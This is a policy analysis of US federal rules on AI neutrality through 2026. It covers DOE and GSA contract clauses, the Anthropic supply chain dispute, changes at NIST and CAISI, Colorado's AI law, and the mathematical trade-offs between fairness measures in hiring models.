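The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May 8 letter to contracting officers, includes a contract clause that is stricter than the order in one respect. The clause requires contractors to ensure that a model's default answers do not promote or disadvantage "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", while the order's ban on encoding judgments covers only what developers do intentionally. A company whose model picked up a political bias from its training data might therefore satisfy that ban and still breach the clause. The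 department in effect judges neutrality by results rather than intent, much like the disparate impact rules that David Sacks objects to.

Department of Energy contractors must test for "ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias", verify compliance every year and correct material bias at their own expense. If they don't, the department can withhold payment, suspend the tool, record the failure in their performance evaluations or end the contract. It is less clear who designs the tests, because the clause refers to "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites".

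The letter also defines algorithmic bias as "systematic prejudice or unfairness in AI outcomes" and has officials consider civil rights before they buy an AI system. Much of this would have been consistent with Biden's order. At least in this department, the campaign against woke AI has not displaced testing for discrimination. But the letter excludes much of the department's work, including its management and operating contracts, under which contractors run most of the national laboratories.

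### The GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies use, so its standard terms reach many vendors. On March 6, it released a draft AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft restored DEI as the example of a dogma, now written as "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". It also prohibited contractors from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments, and omitted the order's exception for judgments that users request or can see. But it required contractors only to "make commercial efforts" to comply.

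The draft would have let GSA test a model at any time for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", without revealing its questions or methods. Another provision would have barred an AI system from refusing a government request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". That would have overridden many of the rules that trust and safety teams write, although GSA added that vendors wouldn't have to retrain their models.

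*GSA's New AI Clause*, by the law firm Baker Botts, said that companies increasingly test for demographic bias because state laws require it, and warned that the government might treat those programmes as prohibited ideological content. The Energy Department later demanded demographic testing, which suggests that agencies don't have to read the principles that way, but its demand doesn't bind GSA.

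GSA put off adopting the clause and published a revision on June 17. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) write in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the clause's new title narrowed the subject from AI systems in general to data within LLMs. The revision drew more than 75 comments. Many companies sell software that runs on someone else's model, and the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade group for contractors, wrote that such firms "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, which sells data software to the government, made a similar complaint and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The Business Software Alliance asked GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts and to recognise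 that developers and government customers share responsibility.

GSA conceded much of this. In late September it issued the clause as a class deviation (a policy that takes effect before formal rulemaking), effective October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the term "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared, along with the ban on encoding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to build an LLM that prioritises accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity and acknowledges uncertainty, a softer version of the truth-seeking principle. The order's phrase "historical accuracy", which recalls the Gemini pictures, has become "accuracy".

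| Text | Wording on ideology |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14319, July 2025 | No manipulation in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI"; no intentional partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can see them |
| OMB memo M-26-04, December 2025 | The same, without "such as DEI" |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Names "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as a dogma; no exception for judgments the user asks for or can see |
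| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | Default answers may not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint |
| GSA clause, effective October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity; the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |

However, GSA kept considerable power over vendors. It can still run its own tests, and it can now suspend a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor dealt with performance problems. If GSA ends a contract for cause, the contractor's share of decommissioning costs can't exceed 25% of the affected order. Contractors must still provide, on request, documents and testing methods tied to the Unbiased AI Principles, even though the clause no longer lists those principles.

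Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, greeted the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah". In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, she called the requirement technically and contractually unworkable, but noted that GSA could only do so much while the order stands. The order still directs agencies to buy only compliant models and to write compliance into their LLM contracts. GSA's clause alone hardly seems to meet the contract requirement, so agencies that buy through GSA may need additional terms.

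Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, could still change the clause's text. The law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reported that GSA planned to add the clause to its main schedule of government-wide contracts on November 6. On November 27, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) still described the clause as a deviation with rulemaking to follow.

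### Vague terms and free speech

Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing government models for bias but objects to the phrase "unsolicited ideological content", which people will interpret differently and officials could use as a pretext for rejecting a vendor. The administration's best reply is that some of the vagueness is deliberate. Trump told OMB to avoid being too prescriptive so that companies could take different approaches, and a detailed federal list of acceptable political answers would be far worse. That is a good argument for broad principles but a weaker one for secret tests, because a vendor can't correct a fault without knowing what the government counts as one.

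The free speech objection depends on how far the rules reach. An agency can reasonably prefer a chatbot that doesn't lecture its staff. But the Supreme Court has limited the conditions the government can attach to its money. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), it struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV/AIDS must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court distinguished between conditions that define a government programme and conditions that control what recipients say outside it. The case concerned grants, not purchases, but if the same distinction applies, a requirement for the version of a chatbot that an agency uses would probably survive a challenge, while a demand that the company change its public version would be much more doubtful.

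None of the federal texts requires that. In practice, a company might still find it easier to change one model for everybody, because training a separate one for the government is expensive. Writing a system prompt for government users would be cheaper, and the disclosure rules seem intended to cover that kind of adjustment.

Some critics compare the rules with China's controls on chatbots. In both countries, officials identify ideas that a model should not favour, but the rules differ greatly in scope and penalty. China's rules cover chatbots offered to the public, whereas an American company that rejects the Unbiased AI Principles loses federal business but can sell the same model to everyone else. The comparison would be stronger if agencies used contracts to punish a company for its politics.

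A more practical weakness is that vendors supply most of the evidence about their own products. None of the four documents in OMB's minimum package has to include a test of political slant, so an agency could complete the paperwork without anyone asking the model a political question. System prompts don't fill the gap, because training can slant a model even when its prompt is neutral. Disclosure is still useful because it would expose deliberate instructions like those xAI gave Grok, and it lets outsiders argue about a company's choices without giving officials the final say. To detect unintended slant, agencies have to test the model's answers. OMB allows them to ask for such tests, Energy requires them, and GSA can run its own.

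### Enforcement and the Anthropic dispute

The official texts set out what vendors must do and what actions agencies may take against them, but they contain no record of enforcement, such as a model failing a neutrality test or an agency ending a contract under the principles. A failed test might not become public anyway, because the March draft let the government decide whether to share results even with the contractor.

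The government's best-known break with an AI company happened for another reason. On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and called it a "radical left, woke company" on social media. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that he and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, also designated the company a supply chain risk and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

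The dispute was about what the military could use Claude for. Anthropic's contract terms barred lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance, and the company refused to relax them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). A model could give balanced answers about abortion and taxes and still refuse to help select targets. Hegseth had treated political bias and usage limits as separate matters in a January 2026 strategy memo, which rejected both ideological "tuning" and usage policies that limit lawful military work. Although both involve a company building its own values into a product that the government wants to control, we can learn little about one from evidence about the other.

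GSA's dealings with Anthropic also suggest that slanted answers were not the obstacle. On October 27, eight days after its clause took effect, the agency announced an expanded agreement that gives federal agencies a 40% discount on Claude usage (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

Courts have split over the administration's actions against Anthropic. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the administration had unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*). The ruling doesn't give Anthropic a right to government business, since Lin (2026) had written in a preliminary order in March that the Pentagon remained free to switch to other AI providers by lawful means.

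On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under a 2018 supply chain law. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. On November 20, with the request still pending, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

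## Which harms federal standards and state laws address

Purchasing rules affect only companies that sell to the government, while technical standards and state laws can affect all the others. The Trump administration has set out to change both the standards and the laws.

Most federal work on AI standards happens at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes voluntary technical standards. Companies often follow them because customers and legislators treat them as a mark of good practice. Colorado's 2024 AI law, which the administration later attacked, named a NIST guide as a benchmark for companies' risk policies.

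### NIST's guide to AI risks

NIST published that guide, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), in January 2023 to help organisations identify, measure and manage the risks of their AI systems. It describes trustworthy systems as safe, secure, reliable, transparent, explainable, protective of privacy and "fair with their harmful biases managed". In the summary, NIST warns that AI without proper controls can "amplify, perpetuate, or exacerbate inequitable or undesirable outcomes", and lists "the environment, and the planet" among the things that AI may harm. The summary does not mention misinformation, which NIST covered in July 2024 in a companion document on generative AI, under the heading "information integrity".

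NIST used "bias" broadly in its framework to cover bias that enters through institutions, data and human judgment, and noted that all three kinds can occur without any intent to discriminate. It also tied fairness to "equality and equity". Conservatives usually take equality to mean the same rules for everyone and equity to mean similar results for every group, and they object when government guidance recommends equity. NIST also asked organisations to prioritise diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce that manages AI risks.

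### What changed after January 2025

The Biden administration had also set up a US AI Safety Institute at NIST to test advanced models, with help from a consortium of companies, universities and nonprofit groups. In March 2025 Wired reported that consortium members had received a new research agreement. It no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills NIST wanted from them, and it added "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness" as a priority. It also no longer encouraged work on models that discriminate by race, sex, age or wealth, or on ways to label synthetic content. The agreement is good evidence of what officials wanted researchers to work on, but it doesn't show what the researchers then did.

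In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" but gave no example of the institute censoring anything. The consortium's name also lost the word "safety", and by March 2026 NIST was calling it the AI Consortium. In slides for an advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed a "re-envisioned" consortium among its coming projects.

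CAISI has since changed its name again. Trump signed an order on September 29, 2026, under which NIST is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications. The centre's current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the June 2025 mission almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The White House released the AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, the day Trump signed the order on federal purchasing. It contains the most direct instruction about the framework, which is that NIST revise the AI RMF to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". In June 2026 NIST wrote on the framework's main page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, that the document was under revision, and in August it still called a revised version "in progress". No revised text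 seems to have appeared since, so the 2023 wording stands.

Deleting those three subjects might change the framework less than either side expects, because misinformation matters more in the 2024 companion document and the environment gets only brief attention. What NIST does with "harmful bias", which isn't on the plan's list, matters more. If NIST removes only the passage on workforce diversity, companies will still have federal guidance to check for discrimination, but they will lose that guidance if NIST decides that all work on group disparities counts as DEI.

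### Security risks and Chinese models

CAISI's mission is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The institute was already testing for such dangers under Biden, and in November 2024 it launched a task force, which CAISI still leads, with the defence, energy and homeland security departments. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, gave the view of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that the institute's core mission had continued under a new name, which is about right for its security work.

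NIST now also tests whether attackers can hijack AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a NIST report on how to handle cyberattacks on AI systems and harms from misuse or malfunction. Some research on fake content has also survived, though its purpose has changed. NIST has been preparing a benchmark for tools that detect deepfakes in court evidence.

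The Action Plan also asked NIST to test Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American models it used for comparison. This was in effect a misinformation assessment, because CAISI had to decide which political claims were false.

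The administration can reasonably reply that a foreign government's propaganda is a security matter, and that Chinese law requires models to follow the party line. That explains why NIST would start with China. But testing models for propaganda uses the same method as misinformation research, which is hard to square with the charge that such research is inherently political. The consortium's 2025 agreement also called for work on ideological bias, but the March 2026 slides list no programme for testing American models for it. For now, the agencies that buy the models are responsible for that testing.

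### An unpublished testing framework

A newer federal scheme is harder to assess. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), a June 2026 order encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators 30 days of access to their models before release. By August 1, the White House had finished a voluntary framework for reviewing the models, but it did not publish the framework.

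Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued for the text on September 1. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, wrote for the group that officials might not act in good faith, given the administration's record of pitting companies against one another and retaliating against AI firms. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the records include the seven-page framework and messages naming the "trusted partners" who may use a model early, and that the government withheld them mainly on grounds of national security and a cybersecurity law. The government's descriptions of the records don't suggest a test of political slant, but because the text is secret, outsiders can't confirm that there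 isn't one, or that a company's politics doesn't affect how officials treat it.

### Colorado and the charge of false results

On December 11, 2025, Trump extended the argument to state laws. In Executive Order 14365, he wrote that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The order's other rationale is cost, which is the only one officials gave in a later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

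Because a president can't repeal a state law by order, Trump told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that make models alter truthful outputs. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money and asked his advisers to draft a bill that would override state AI laws. The bill must exempt state child safety laws, but that exemption would not stop the task force from challenging one in court.

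Colorado's law, passed in May 2024, would have required the developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance, health care and similar matters. It defined such discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact", so an unequal result was not enough by itself. The law mostly exempted chatbots that only answer questions, if their usage policies banned discriminatory or harmful content. That condition somewhat supports David Sacks's fear that discrimination laws will affect what chatbots say. The rest of the law concerned decisions about people and would have had little effect on a chatbot's account of the American Revolution.

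Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that Colorado's AI law violated its freedom of speech. The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Relying on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, it argued that companies could prevent unequal outcomes only if they "expressly use demographic characteristics" when they build their models, in a passage quoted by the law firm Proskauer. It also objected that the law exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law for the time being, and the judge suspended the case's deadlines, according to Cole's *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*.

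The law never took effect. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a replacement that had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The new law drops what DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) calls an "affirmative duty" to prevent algorithmic discrimination. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that it also drops annual impact assessments but retains duties to disclose the use of automated tools and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and a company can no longer use a contract to make someone else pay for its own discriminatory use of these tools (Holland & Knight, 2026).

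The replacement is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted that xAI's pending suit could delay it. Federal pressure probably contributed to the rewrite, but it wasn't the only cause. Polis had voiced doubts when he signed the original, and businesses had lobbied against it from the start.

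### A hiring example

Colorado's retreat removed the order's main example, but the argument applies to disparate impact law in general. The Supreme Court recognised the disparate impact test in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company had required a high school diploma for certain jobs. The requirement excluded far more black applicants than white ones, and the company could not show that it was related to the work. Congress wrote the test into employment law in 1991. A worker must show that a practice has very unequal effects. The employer can then defend it as job-related and necessary for the business, but the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally good alternative with less unequal effects. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but workers can still sue.

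Under a federal guideline from 1978, one group's selection rate is usually a warning sign if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and assessors rate 50 of group A and 20 of group B as qualified. A model that tries to predict those ratings then selects applicants as follows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
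| Qualified, according to the assessors | 50 | 20 |
| Selected by the model | 50 | 20 |
| Selected and qualified | 40 | 16 |
| Precision (share of those selected who are qualified) | 80% | 80% |
| Detection (share of the qualified whom the model selects) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate (share of the unqualified whom the model selects) | 20% | 5% |

The model selects half of group A and a fifth of group B. The ratio between those rates is 0.4, half the guideline's threshold of 0.8. To reach 0.8 without changing group A's results, the employer would have to select 40 people from group B. The assessors rated only 20 people in that group "qualified", so at least 20 of the 40 would be unqualified by their ratings. The employer could instead cut group A's places to 25, but it would then turn away at least 25 qualified people.

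Conservatives can fairly say that this is what Trump meant by false results. Even a perfect model, which selected everyone with a "qualified" rating and nobody else, would have a ratio of 0.4. An employer that fears a lawsuit has a reason to make its predictions less accurate, although the law allows it to defend them. It can also lose a lawsuit for overcorrecting. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding a promotion exam because too few black firefighters had scored well enough. Still, an employer can often narrow a gap without considering race in individual hiring decisions, for example by dropping a requirement that does not predict performance.

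The main reply is that the ratings may be wrong. Suppose that 40 people in group B can do the job, and that the assessors overlooked half of them. Selecting those 40 would bring the ratio to exactly 0.8 without hiring anyone unqualified. The model would still look 80% precise in both groups, because the employer is checking it against the same faulty ratings it learned from. In that case the original selection would be the false one. The table doesn't show whether the ratings are right. An employer could find out more by hiding applicants' identities from the assessors, or by tracking how well the people it hires perform, though it would still know little about the people it rejected. Tests that change only the name on a CV avoid this difficulty.

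### Why accuracy doesn't settle the matter

The model treats the groups equally on precision and detection but not on false positives. An unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to get through as one from group B. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that a gap like this is unavoidable. If *p* is the share of a group that is qualified, then:

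false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × detection

For group A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, and for group B 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. When the groups have different shares of qualified people, an imperfect model that selects some qualified people can't equalise all three measures. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that give each person a probability of being qualified. Their three conditions are that a score such as 70% means a 70% chance in both groups, that people who turn out to be qualified have the same average score in both groups, and that people who turn out not to be qualified do too. All three conditions can hold only if the prediction is perfect or the groups have equal shares of qualified people.

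The problem first drew wide attention in criminal justice. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had wrongly labelled 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The tool's maker replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both sides were largely right about the numbers but disagreed about which measure mattered.

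A rule that every measure must come out equal is therefore usually impossible to satisfy, which is a problem for anyone writing a broad ban on disparities. But telling developers to aim for accuracy and ignore fairness doesn't avoid the choice. In the example, the model is right about 80 of group A's 100 applicants and 92 of group B's. A model that rejected everyone in group B would still be right about 80 of them, the same score as for group A, even though it rejected every qualified applicant. Overall accuracy gives equal weight to rejecting a good applicant and hiring a bad one, but an airline hiring pilots would weigh those mistakes very differently from a warehouse hiring for the Christmas rush.
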